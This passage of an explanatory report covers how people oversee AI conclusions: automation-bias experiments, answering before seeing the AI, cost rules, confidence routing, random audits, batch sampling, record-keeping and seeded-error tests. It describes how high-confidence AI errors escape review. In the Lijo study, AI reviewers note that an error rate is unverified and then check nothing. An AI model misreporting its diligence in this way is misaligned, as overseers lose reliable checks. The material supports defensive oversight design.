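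DeepMind offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus helped only people who worked without AI, raising their accuracy from 61% to 67% on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. Even with the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed its mistakes. Among people offered the bonus, the advantage of seeing quotations shrank to 3.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

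### Which display suits which cases

Whether the full display is worse than the quotations alone depends on p, here the share of the cases people see in which the AI is wrong. With the rates from DeepMind's experiment, the earlier formula for yes-or-no answers, pm + (1 − p)f, gives fewer errors for the full display if p is below about 26%. On the 280 uncertain sentences p was 39.5%, so people made fewer errors with the quotations alone. But if p is below about 24%, the AI's own verdicts are more accurate than people's with either display. On these figures, the full display would be the best choice only if p is between about 24% and 26%.

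The exact limits are unreliable, because people would probably have a lower m and f on easier sentences. The more reliable general point is that verdicts and explanations help most when the AI is usually right, which is also when an organisation that cares only about accuracy may not need the person at all. If a system decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to people, its designers should be especially reluctant to show those people its conclusions.

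The AI alone was 87.7% accurate on the full set of sentences. This division of work raised accuracy to 89.3% when people without AI help decided the 280 uncertain sentences by majority vote, and to 91.3% when people who saw the search results and quotations decided them.

The quotations may not account for all of the last two points. The ten-group comparison had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the 91.3% comes from an extra round. The researchers opened that round to everyone who had taken part before, and they name practice as a possible cause of the good result. They also chose the 62% threshold and measured accuracy on the same sentences, which tends to make such a method look slightly better than it is.

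### Practised reviewers gained nothing

A later round with the same pool of people supports the suspicion about practice. Individuals working without help were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. People who saw the quotations did no better. People who saw the full output with confidence scores did worse, at 70.0%, a statistically significant difference.

| Who decided the uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
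|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Practised people without AI help | 90.3% |
| Practised people who saw search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised people who saw the full output with confidence | 88.9% |

Without help, practised people were 90.3% accurate, whereas unpractised people had been 89.3% accurate. Practice may therefore account for about half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, although the number of votes per sentence differed between rounds.

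The practised group had probably learned to find good evidence for themselves, so the AI's quotations added little. Its verdicts could still lead them to wrong answers. A company that tests a display only on new staff may therefore keep using it long after it has stopped helping. The company can check whether the display still helps by occasionally hiding the AI's output from some reviewers, on cases where the right answer is known, and comparing their results with those of reviewers who see it.

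The exact percentages are of limited use today because the fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, and those it did make might be harder for a person to spot.

### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

Another compromise is to have reviewers enter their own answer, then show them the AI's and let them change it. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing* technique because it forces reviewers to think about the case before they can rely on the AI. Agreeing with the AI also saves them little effort, since they have already done the work.

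*To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. A more recent study, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, had consistent results. Laypeople and physicians both deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who saw a language model's explanation first.

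A trial in *npj Digital Medicine* tested the technique with an AI that gradually failed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

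The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had written its recommendations themselves. These were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so m equals the error rate, which was 48% for those who answered first and 35% for the others.

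The trial is good evidence against a large benefit from answering first under these conditions, but only weak evidence of harm. The groups had only 24 people each, and the gap of 12.5 points is about 1.7 times its standard error, so on its own it could be due to chance. The difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed over the four blocks was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction to the one the researchers had predicted.

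The participants' first answers help to explain the result. Their accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so they could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts. But their confidence fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt their own judgment when the AI's answer differed from theirs. Answering first may have made this worse, because a person who has committed to "normal" clearly sees each time a supposedly excellent system labels the same heart "abnormal".

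After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, three in each group. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed the change.

Real systems rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and doctors normally know more about a patient than they can learn from one sound recording. The participants also received no feedback on their answers. With feedback, they might have learned to distrust the AI. People in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed fewer wrong answers when they had both feedback and a bonus.

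### Keeping the first answer

The trial suggests a better use for reviewers' first answers, which is to store them and count how often they disagree with the AI. In the last block, every correct first answer contradicted the AI, so a program that counted disagreements could have raised an alarm, although most of the participants never noticed a problem. An organisation that asks reviewers to answer first but keeps only their final answers loses much of this independent check, because by then people have changed many of their answers to match the AI's.

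Another trial shows that the AI's answer can also depend on the person's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, and 82% when they gave their own first. The 3-point difference between the last two could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

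This does not contradict the case for answering first. The AI scored 87% alone, so clinicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The trial provides little evidence about how well either order protects people from an AI's mistakes.

The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently, but when clinicians went first, it received their diagnoses along with the case. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the clinician did. A clinician who found all three diagnoses in the AI's list might have seen this as confirmation, although the AI had probably taken some of them from the clinician.

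To get two independent opinions, a system has to hide the AI's answer from the person and the person's answer from the AI until both are final. Someone still has to settle the disagreements, usually while seeing both answers, and in *Beyond AI advice* that person often sided with the AI when it was wrong. A system could easily try labeling the answers A and B instead of naming their sources. Without the source label, the teachers who corrected a harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI could not have treated AI and human grades differently on that basis.

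## Choosing which conclusions people review

A careful second reading of a company report can take ten minutes or more, while an AI system can extract thousands of figures in a day. Few organisations can pay people to check all of them carefully. They can instead review everything quickly, focus on the conclusions that would do the most damage if wrong or that have the lowest confidence, or check a random sample to decide whether to accept or redo the whole batch.

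### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a conclusion is wrong with probability p, and an error that gets through costs L, in money or in minutes of someone's time. If nobody checks, the expected cost is pL. If a check costs k and the reviewer misses a share m of errors, the expected cost with a check is k + pmL. Checking is therefore cheaper if

p(1 − m)L > k

The left side is the loss a check is expected to prevent. If correcting an error also takes time, that time has to be subtracted from L.

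In an example from Lijo, a brief contains nine figures, each figure takes three minutes to look up, and a missed error wastes ten hours (600 minutes). A full check takes 27 minutes and finds any error, so it breaks even when p, the chance that the brief contains an error, is 27/600, or 4.5%. If the reviewer missed 40% of errors, the break-even point would rise to 27/(0.6 × 600), or 7.5%.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Lonkar (2026) accounts for this in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* by using r, the error rate after review. A check is then worth making if (p − r)L > k. For the reviewer in the earlier yes-or-no calculations, the break-even point rises from 7.7% with no charge for checking time to 14.6% at Lijo's costs.

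To use the rule, someone has to measure the error rate, p, on conclusions that people have already checked. If n randomly chosen conclusions are all correct, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below 4.5%, so that people can stop checking, therefore takes about 67 briefs without an error. Lonkar calculates that showing it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without an error. More are needed if the cases are not independent, as with several pages from one bank statement.

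### AI reviewers with the costs in their instructions

Lijo tested whether AI reviewers running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 follow the rule. No people took part, so the results don't show what human reviewers would do. The reviewers' instructions gave the times above and the share of briefs that contained an error. When that share was 2%, the reviewers checked nothing in three out of four reviews, in line with the rule. When it was 10% or more, they checked all nine figures in every review. At 5%, a full check took slightly less time than the expected loss from checking nothing (27 minutes against 30), but they did a full check in only 54% of reviews.

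The reviewers also hardly ever checked only part of a brief. In 96% of reviews, they looked up either no figures or all nine. In a separate test, reviewers who could make only one lookup caught about a third of the errors and missed the rest because they often looked up the wrong figure. With an error rate of 5%, the expected time lost with a single lookup would be 3 + 0.05 × 0.68 × 600, or about 23 minutes, which is less than with either a full check or none. This estimate comes from only 25 faulty briefs.

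The rule gives bad results if p is wrong. In the earlier example, the reviewers' instructions gave an error rate of 3% when the true rate was 30%. The reviewers saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors they missed led to a loss of 135 minutes per brief. Lijo then added an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified, which barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer wrote that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

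Lijo's mathematical model suggests that it is safer to overestimate an AI system's error rate than to underestimate it. Suppose a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error, and errors are common enough to be worth looking for. A checker who believes the system is ten times as accurate as it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the damage from missed errors, while one who believes it is ten times less accurate than it is loses seven minutes.

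### Reviewing everything

Reviewing everything makes sense if nearly every conclusion has a p above the break-even point and reviewers have enough time for each one. A reviewer with 1,000 conclusions and a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes per conclusion. That may be enough to compare a number with a table cell, but not to work out whether the table covers the whole company. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that reviewing every case at the same depth makes scrutiny appear equal while each case gets less of it.

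This failure is hard to see in the records, because every conclusion has a reviewer's approval. The clearest signs are that reviewers spend less time on each conclusion as the volume grows, and that they approve conclusions without opening the source. An organisation can notice both if its software logs how long each review takes and whether the reviewer opened the source.

### Routing by consequence

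An organisation can instead send people the conclusions where mistakes would have the worst consequences. Lonkar proposes that, before testing a system, the fields in financial documents be sorted into five classes, from cosmetic details to facts with legal or safety consequences. A field's class depends on how it will be used. A date might be moderately important in a search index but belong in the highest class if it determines a filing deadline.

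Consequence alone is not enough to decide which conclusions to review, because the cost rule multiplies it by the chance of an error. The table shows three invented figures. Checking any of them takes six minutes and catches 80% of errors.

| Figure | Chance of error | Cost of a missed error | Expected loss a check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background figure in an internal draft | 20% | 20 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
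| Figure in a published report | 2% | 600 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| Figure that sets the interest rate on a loan | 0.5% | 6,000 minutes | 24 minutes |

A team that prioritized checks only by the chance of error would start with the background figure, the only one of the three that is not worth checking. If there isn't enough time for every worthwhile check, the team should start with those that prevent the most loss per minute.

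Choosing conclusions for review by how much harm an error would do requires knowing how people will use each one, and the method fails when that use changes. A bank might set the terms of a loan using an emissions figure from a research database, where nobody thought the figure worth checking. Small errors can also add up: if a system records hundreds of minor figures in the wrong unit, each may do little harm, but their total could be badly wrong. The organisation often discovers such a failure only after the harm is done, when it traces a serious mistake back to a figure it had classed as unimportant.

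### Routing by confidence

Routing by confidence means using the AI's answer where its confidence is high and sending the rest to people. If the confidence scores are well calibrated, p is 100% minus the score, and the cost rule gives the threshold. At Lijo's costs, a perfect reviewer should check everything with a score below 95.5%, and a reviewer who misses 40% of errors should check everything below 92.5%. Conclusions with different consequences need different thresholds.

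If a system's confidence scores are badly calibrated, a threshold that looks sensible can send people far too many cases. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on industrial surfaces and sends a case to a person if its confidence is below 90%. The classifier was right in 268 of 270 test cases, but its confidence was below the threshold in 237 of the 270. People would have had to review 88% of the cases, which included both errors. The system made no errors in the 33 cases it could have accepted automatically, but 33 cases are too few to show that automatic acceptance is safe, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on such cases runs from 89% to 100%.

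The scores also have to separate right answers from wrong ones. Even perfectly calibrated scores are useless for routing if every case gets the same one, as with the clean tables and blurred scans earlier. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) compared two models, Jev and Laya, that judged online content. Jev was consistently more accurate on its high-confidence decisions than on its decisions overall. Laya's confidence was a weaker guide to which of its decisions were right, even on a test where its Brier score was competitive.

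### An experiment in dividing the work

An AI's low confidence is a reason to involve a person only if the person will do better than the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for deciding when to use the AI's answer and when to let a person decide with the AI's help, and tests it on fact-checking.

In a July 2024 study, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material were true or false. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates beforehand. Participants could also search the web, and they learned the right answer after every statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $20.

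The method compares the AI's accuracy with that of people who see its estimate, at each value of the estimate. If the AI's estimate is 81%, answering "true" without involving anyone will be right 81% of the time. Participants who saw an estimate of 81% were right about 79% of the time, so it is better to automate such cases. At an estimate of 50%, the AI alone is right half the time, while participants were right 62% of the time. People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

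Agarwal and colleagues also use these measurements to predict results for arrangements that nobody has tried. They assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the display words it or whether it belongs to one statement or is an average for a group. In September 2024 they tested their predictions on another 2,000 people, who each worked under five arrangements. The table also shows the AI's accuracy without people for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody had to judge.

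| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
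| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last arrangement performed best, as predicted, but its 0.2-point advantage over the one above it could be due to chance. Almost all the benefit came from deciding who handled each statement. Showing people an uncertain estimate added little, so an organisation that pays for reviewers' time might reasonably leave it out to save a little money.

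All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. People who worked without the AI's estimates did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI is confident about also tend to be easier for people. The assumption behind the method is therefore not exactly true, but it was close enough to pick the best arrangement here.

People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident because they gave its estimates too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues trace this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how people respond to the AI's estimates would add only 0.1. The professional radiologists in the earlier study also gave AI predictions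 too little weight, but they judged the reliability of their own readings fairly well. Advice to trust the AI more might therefore help radiologists, but it would do little for people who are overconfident in the way these participants were.

People also tried less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. This made people's judgements only slightly less accurate, and the effect was clearest for statements the AI rated as probably false.

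In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 86.4% accurate on a sample of the same statements when it could search the web. The best arrangement would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o on the same sample, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's estimates and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of the answers counted as Sol's errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

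The limits of 33% and 69% are specific to these participants and statements, and they give every mistake equal weight. An organisation would need to measure its own reviewers in the same way, using conclusions it already knows to be true or false.

### Confident mistakes

If people review only the conclusions in which an AI system has low confidence, they will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Suppose a system extracts 1,000 emissions figures. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 99%, and the organisation sends only the other 200 to a reviewer. If the scores were calibrated, about eight of the 800 would be wrong. But 40 are wrong, because the system mistakes tables that cover a single subsidiary for tables that cover the whole group. The digits are clear, so its confidence stays high.

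| | Sent to the reviewer | Accepted automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong before review | 50 | 40 |
| Caught | 30 | 0 |
| Still wrong | 20 | 40 |

The reviewer correctly rejects 30 of 200 figures, which makes the routing seem to work, although 60 of the 90 errors remain. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 40 errors, because they are never sent for review, and raising the threshold from 90% to 98% would not change that. If the number of these unreviewed errors doubled after a software update, the reviewer's queue would stay the same.

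The organisation can notice the problem only by checking some of the figures it normally accepts without review. If someone carefully checks 100 of the 800, chosen at random, they should find about five errors instead of the one expected at a 1% error rate. If the true rate were 1%, they would find four or more only about 2% of the time. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks figures that look suspicious will tend to pass over clean tables.

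Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use such spot checks to adjust the threshold. People review every decision below the threshold and a random share of those above it. Each error found above the threshold raises it, so that people review more, and each error found below lowers it slightly. Suppose people want no more than 10% of the AI's errors to escape review, spot-check 5% of the decisions above the threshold, and set the step size, which controls how fast the threshold moves, to 0.01. Each error found in a spot check then raises the threshold by 17 percentage points, while each error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.1 points. The upward step is much larger partly because each error found in a 5% sample represents about 20 errors.

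Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape review approaches the target even if the confidence scores are worthless, though people would then end up reviewing about 90% of all conclusions. The distance from the target is at most (1/step size + 1/spot-check share) divided by the expected number of errors, or 120 divided by that number in the example. Coming within one percentage point of the target could therefore take 12,000 errors, or 1.2 million conclusions from a system that is wrong 1% of the time. This is a worst case. In most of the researchers' tests, on tasks such as labelling news articles and screening chatbot replies for unsafe content, the share came close to the target much sooner.

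The proof also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they miss 40% of errors both above and below the threshold, 10% of the AI's errors escape because nobody looks at them, and another 36% escape because reviewers accept them.

### Accepting or redoing a whole batch

In batch acceptance, people check a random sample from a batch of conclusions and use the result to accept the whole batch or send it back. This method does not need confidence scores. Factories have long inspected goods this way. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard, also covers maintenance records and administrative procedures.

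A single sampling plan consists of two numbers, as NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* explains in the US standards institute's statistics handbook. One is the sample size, n, and the other is the largest acceptable number of errors in the sample, c. Suppose a team checks 50 conclusions from a much larger batch and accepts the batch if at most one is wrong. The chance that a batch with error rate p passes is the chance of finding no errors plus the chance of finding exactly one:

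(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹

The table gives this chance for a perfect reviewer and for one who misses 40% of errors but never rejects a correct conclusion.

| Share of the batch that is wrong | Chance of passing, perfect reviewer | Chance of passing, reviewer who misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 96% |
| 2% | 74% | 88% |
| 5% | 28% | 56% |
| 10% | 3% | 19% |

If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the plan suits a team that wants to accept batches with 1% errors and stop those with 10%. A batch with 5% errors has more than a one-in-four chance of passing. If the team cannot accept that risk, it needs a larger sample.

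Wrong rejections can cause the plan to reject most good batches. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of correct conclusions, a batch with only 1% errors has a 23% chance of passing, because the reviewer will usually object to at least two of the 50. Someone with more expertise should therefore confirm each error the reviewer reports before the team rejects a batch.

The sample size matters more than the share of the batch it represents. Suppose a team always checks 10% of a batch and accepts it only if the sample has no errors. If 5% of the conclusions are wrong, a batch of 100 will pass nearly 60% of the time, but a batch of 1,000 will pass less than 1% of the time.

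If 2% of the conclusions in a batch of 1,000 are wrong and the batch passes after people check 50, about 19 errors will remain among the other 950. Batch acceptance therefore suits a database used for averages better than one in which a single wrong figure can do serious harm. It also works best when the whole batch comes from similar documents and the same version of the system. If a tenth of the documents are blurred scans, a sample of 50 will contain about five of them, and the batch can pass even if many of the figures from scans are wrong. The team can prevent this by treating the scans as a separate batch.

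If good batches keep failing, the team may have set c too low, or the reviewer may be too strict. If bad batches pass, the team may not find out until users report errors. After rejecting a batch, the team has to change something before running the system again, because the same model with the same instructions will probably repeat many of its mistakes. It can use the errors in the sample to revise the instructions, or have people check every conclusion in the batch. A rerun needs a new random sample, since the revised instructions may have fixed the errors in the old sample without fixing similar ones elsewhere.

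## Recording, auditing and reopening confirmed conclusions

Other people may use a figure for years after a reviewer accepts it. If the company later corrects its report, or an audit reveals an error that reviewers keep missing, someone has to find every conclusion that needs rechecking. They can do this only if the organisation recorded more than the fact that each conclusion was accepted.

### What to store with each decision

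The table shows what a record could contain for a reading like the 533 tonnes of Scope 3 emissions. The details are invented.

| What to store | Example | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion in full | The company's total Scope 3 emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Deciding whether it answers a new question |
| The premises and their versions | A copy of the PDF, the page and cell, and the edition of the accounting rules | Finding what a corrected report affects |
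| The kind of support | Heuristic: a language model read the table (with the model's version and instructions) | Rechecking everything that a faulty version produced |
| What the reviewer saw | The AI's figure and the table, but no confidence score | Separating dependent from independent review |
| What the reviewer checked | The digits, year and scope, but not which part of the company the table covers | Knowing which errors the review could have caught |
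| The decision | Accepted, with the reviewer's name, the date and any earlier answer | Measuring the reviewer's error rates and reversing the decision |

The record of a formally guaranteed conclusion needs to include the formal statement, the list of axioms, and the versions of the proof checker and its library. When Lean's developers fix a bug in the kernel, the owner of the record can find the proofs that the faulty version accepted and recheck them.

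Software can log whether a reviewer opened the PDF, but not whether they considered which part of the company the table covers. A checklist can include that question, but a hurried reviewer may tick every box without considering it.

### Evidence codes and reviewed entries

Biological databases have kept records of this kind for decades. Machines can quickly and cheaply determine a protein's sequence, the order of its building blocks, but finding out what the protein does takes experiments, which biologists have done for only a tiny fraction of known proteins. For the rest, programs infer the function, often by copying it from a similar protein. Biologists call the resulting statement an *annotation*.

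The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary and database of gene functions. Each of its annotations has an *evidence code* for the kind of support behind it. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six categories. These are examples from four of them:

| Code | Support | What a person has done |
|---|---|---|
| IDA, inferred from direct assay | An experiment on the gene's product | Read the paper that reports the experiment |
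| IBA, inferred from biological ancestor | Experiments on related genes, and a model of how the function evolved | Reviewed the inference, which users can trace to the experiments |
| ISS, inferred from sequence or structural similarity | Resemblance to another gene or protein | Approved the inference, with varying amounts of checking |
| IEA, the electronic code | An automatic method | Assessed the method, but not this annotation |

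One automatic method illustrates the last row. A curator, an expert who maintains the database, links a function to a pattern that a family of proteins shares. A program then assigns that function to every protein that matches the pattern. The curator has checked this rule but may never see most of the proteins it applies to.

UniProt, a protein database, marks whole entries as reviewed or unreviewed. An expert has added and evaluated the information in the reviewed section, Swiss-Prot, while automatic systems annotate the unreviewed section, TrEMBL (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). The experts also accept computational predictions, so a reviewed entry may describe a protein that no one has tested in a laboratory.

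A reviewed entry can also change. UniProt (2026) revised the annotations of 506,048 of its 576,073 reviewed entries between its last two releases, though it does not state how many of these revisions were made by people. A scientist who notes only that an entry was "reviewed" may not be able to reconstruct what it contained at the time.

### Two audits of the databases

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked 7,255 annotations in four databases. They chose 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose chemistry was well understood. For each protein a database assigned to one of these families, they tested whether its sequence had the family's known patterns and the amino acids the reaction requires.

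The error rate in Swiss-Prot was close to zero for most families. In the three databases that relied mostly on automatic annotation, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across six larger groups of enzymes. In one of the three, GenBank NR, about 40% of the annotations submitted in 2005 were wrong, compared with almost none of those from 1993.

About 85% of the incorrect annotations in GenBank NR were too specific. They named a particular reaction when the sequence showed only which broad group the enzyme belonged to. A reviewer who confirmed only that two proteins were similar would have accepted many of these errors, because the similarity was real.

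The method did well when Schnoes and colleagues tested it. Published experiments contradicted only six of 1,155 supposed errors, and their classification was right for 26 of 27 proteins that other scientists had since studied in the laboratory. But they chose protein families that are easy to confuse, so the rates do not apply to proteins in general. Swiss-Prot's low error rate may also be partly due to its choice of proteins, since it favours the best-studied ones.

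*Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) found a similar problem in another class of enzymes. It tested 122 sequences in the laboratory and estimated that at least 78% of the class might be wrongly annotated.

Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, reached a more favourable view of automatic annotation. At the time, programs had made more than 98% of Gene Ontology annotations without a curator checking each one. The researchers took annotations from January 2008 and looked at what had happened to them by January 2011. They defined

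reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + rejected + removed)

An annotation counted as confirmed if a new experiment supported it and as rejected if one contradicted it. Average reliability was 0.52 for automatic annotations and 0.33 for those curators made without direct experimental evidence.

Much of that gap came from one evidence code. Curators had removed many mouse gene annotations because they doubted some of the papers cited as evidence. Without that code, the curators' reliability was 0.58, slightly above the programs'.

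The reliability measure covers only annotations that someone tested or removed, so a reliability of 0.52 does not mean that 48% of the annotations were wrong. The measure also counts removals as errors even when the database had only adopted a more cautious policy, which makes reliability look lower. Experiments rarely lead to a recorded statement that a gene lacks a function, which makes reliability look higher.

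The two results are compatible because Swiss-Prot's curators could draw on experiments, while the comparison by Škunca and colleagues excluded curators' annotations based on direct experiments. Human review was most clearly better when the reviewer had good evidence to check the conclusion against. When curators relied on sequence similarity or review articles instead, they did about as well as the programs. A label that shows only that a person approved a conclusion therefore omits the more important fact of what evidence they checked it against.

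### Databases in the age of language models

In January 2026, the protein database UniProt had 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones (UniProt, 2026), so people had reviewed fewer than three in every 1,000. The number of unreviewed entries may have fallen since then, because UniProt planned to limit the database mainly to one representative set of proteins per species after the first half of the year.

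UniProt already uses a language model, ProtNLM, in the unreviewed section. By 2024 the model had named more than 28 million proteins previously labelled "uncharacterized". UniProt was also testing whether language models could draft summaries of papers for its curators.

The Gene Ontology is stricter and does not accept functions predicted by the latest AI methods, because the predictions are not yet precise enough, according to Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025) supports that caution. It reports an expert check of predictions for little-known proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*, which found that the models had much room for improvement and that their confidence was poorly calibrated.

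Gene Ontology curators also tested language models on writing definitions of new terms. Some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. Recording the reviewer's area of expertise would help a later auditor decide which approvals to recheck.

### Measuring a reviewer with seeded errors

Auditing stored conclusions shows how many are wrong, but an organisation also needs to know how well its reviewers catch errors. One method is to mix *seeded errors*, conclusions known to be wrong, with the real ones and count how many of the seeded errors the reviewers accept.

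Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors. The estimate of m, the share of wrong conclusions accepted, is 20/50, or 40%. A simple 95% confidence interval is

m ± 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

With m = 0.4 and n = 50, the square root is 0.069, so the interval is 40% plus or minus about 14 percentage points, or 26% to 54%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 28% to 54%.

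That interval is too wide for many purposes. If 10% of conclusions are wrong before review and the reviewer rejects 5% of correct ones, the error rate among accepted conclusions could be anywhere from about 3% to 6%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many seeded errors. The simple formula also fails at the extremes. If the reviewer caught all 50 seeded errors, it would give an interval of zero width, although the miss rate m could still be as high as about 6%.

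Seeded errors also help to estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewer caught 60 real errors and 60% of the seeded ones, there were probably about 100 real errors in total, so about 40 remain. The ends of Wilson's interval give a range of about 23 to 70 remaining errors.

These estimates assume that the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. In the emissions experiment, misread digits were much easier to catch than misapplied definitions, so an organisation that seeded only misread digits would greatly underestimate m. It is best to copy seeded errors from the system's past mistakes, but they still can't show how reviewers will handle a type of error nobody has noticed.

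Seeding can also change how people work, because they tend to miss fewer errors when errors are common. If 1% of 1,000 conclusions are wrong and an organisation adds 50 seeded errors, the error rate rises to almost 6%. Spreading the 50 over 10,000 conclusions keeps the rate at about 1.5%. The software also has to remove the seeded errors before anyone uses the results.

### The master set

Measuring f, the share of correct conclusions rejected, requires conclusions known to be correct. Census offices put items with known answers into a *master set*. Lyberg describes using one to train coders, to decide who is ready for real work, and to notice when a coder's performance declines. It can also reveal badly defined categories. In the 1970 Swedish census, the master set was most useful for teaching, and coders practised on it for two weeks before they started.

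The known answers usually come from experts and may be wrong. At Statistics Sweden, experts who coded the same forms twice sometimes gave different codes the second time. If 3% of the conclusions that a master set lists as correct are wrong, a perfect reviewer will reject them and seem to have an f of 3%. Experts should therefore recheck any item on which several good reviewers disagree with the master set.

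Some errors on the master set are not the reviewer's fault. When Statistics Sweden traced the causes of wrong industry codes in its labour force survey, it attributed only about 24% of them entirely to the coder. Most came from the list of codes or the aids for using it, so retraining the coders would not have fixed them.

### Auditing both piles

Seeded errors and master sets test reviewers on chosen cases. A second person can check how reviewers handled real cases by re-reviewing a random sample. This auditor should not see the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision, since even the experts who checked death certificates found fewer errors when they could see the original codes. The sample must include both rejected and accepted conclusions.

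In the earlier batch of 1,000 conclusions, the reviewer accepted 885 and rejected 115. Suppose an auditor re-reviews a fifth of each group and makes no mistakes.

| | Audited | Correct | Wrong | Estimated correct in whole pile | Estimated wrong in whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 177 | 171 | 6 | 855 | 30 |
| Rejected | 23 | 9 | 14 | 45 | 70 |

The reviewer accepted 30 of about 100 wrong conclusions, so m is 30%, and rejected 45 of about 900 correct ones, so f is 5%. An audit of only the accepted conclusions would have found that about 3.4% of them were wrong, but it would not have provided enough information to calculate m or f.

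The estimate of 30 wrong acceptances is based on only six cases, and its 95% interval is about 14 to 64. The problem is worse when errors are rare. If only four of 944 accepted conclusions were wrong, a sample of 200 would probably contain one of them or none. When errors are this rare, estimating m with seeded errors takes less work, but the audit is still useful for finding unfamiliar kinds of error.

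Real auditors also make mistakes. One who wrongly rejects 5% of correct conclusions would raise about nine false alarms among the 171 correct ones in the accepted sample, more than the six real errors. An expert should therefore settle each disagreement between the auditor and the first reviewer. Mixing the two samples also helps, because the auditor then can't tell what the first reviewer decided from which sample a conclusion is in.

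### What acceptance and agreement rates leave out

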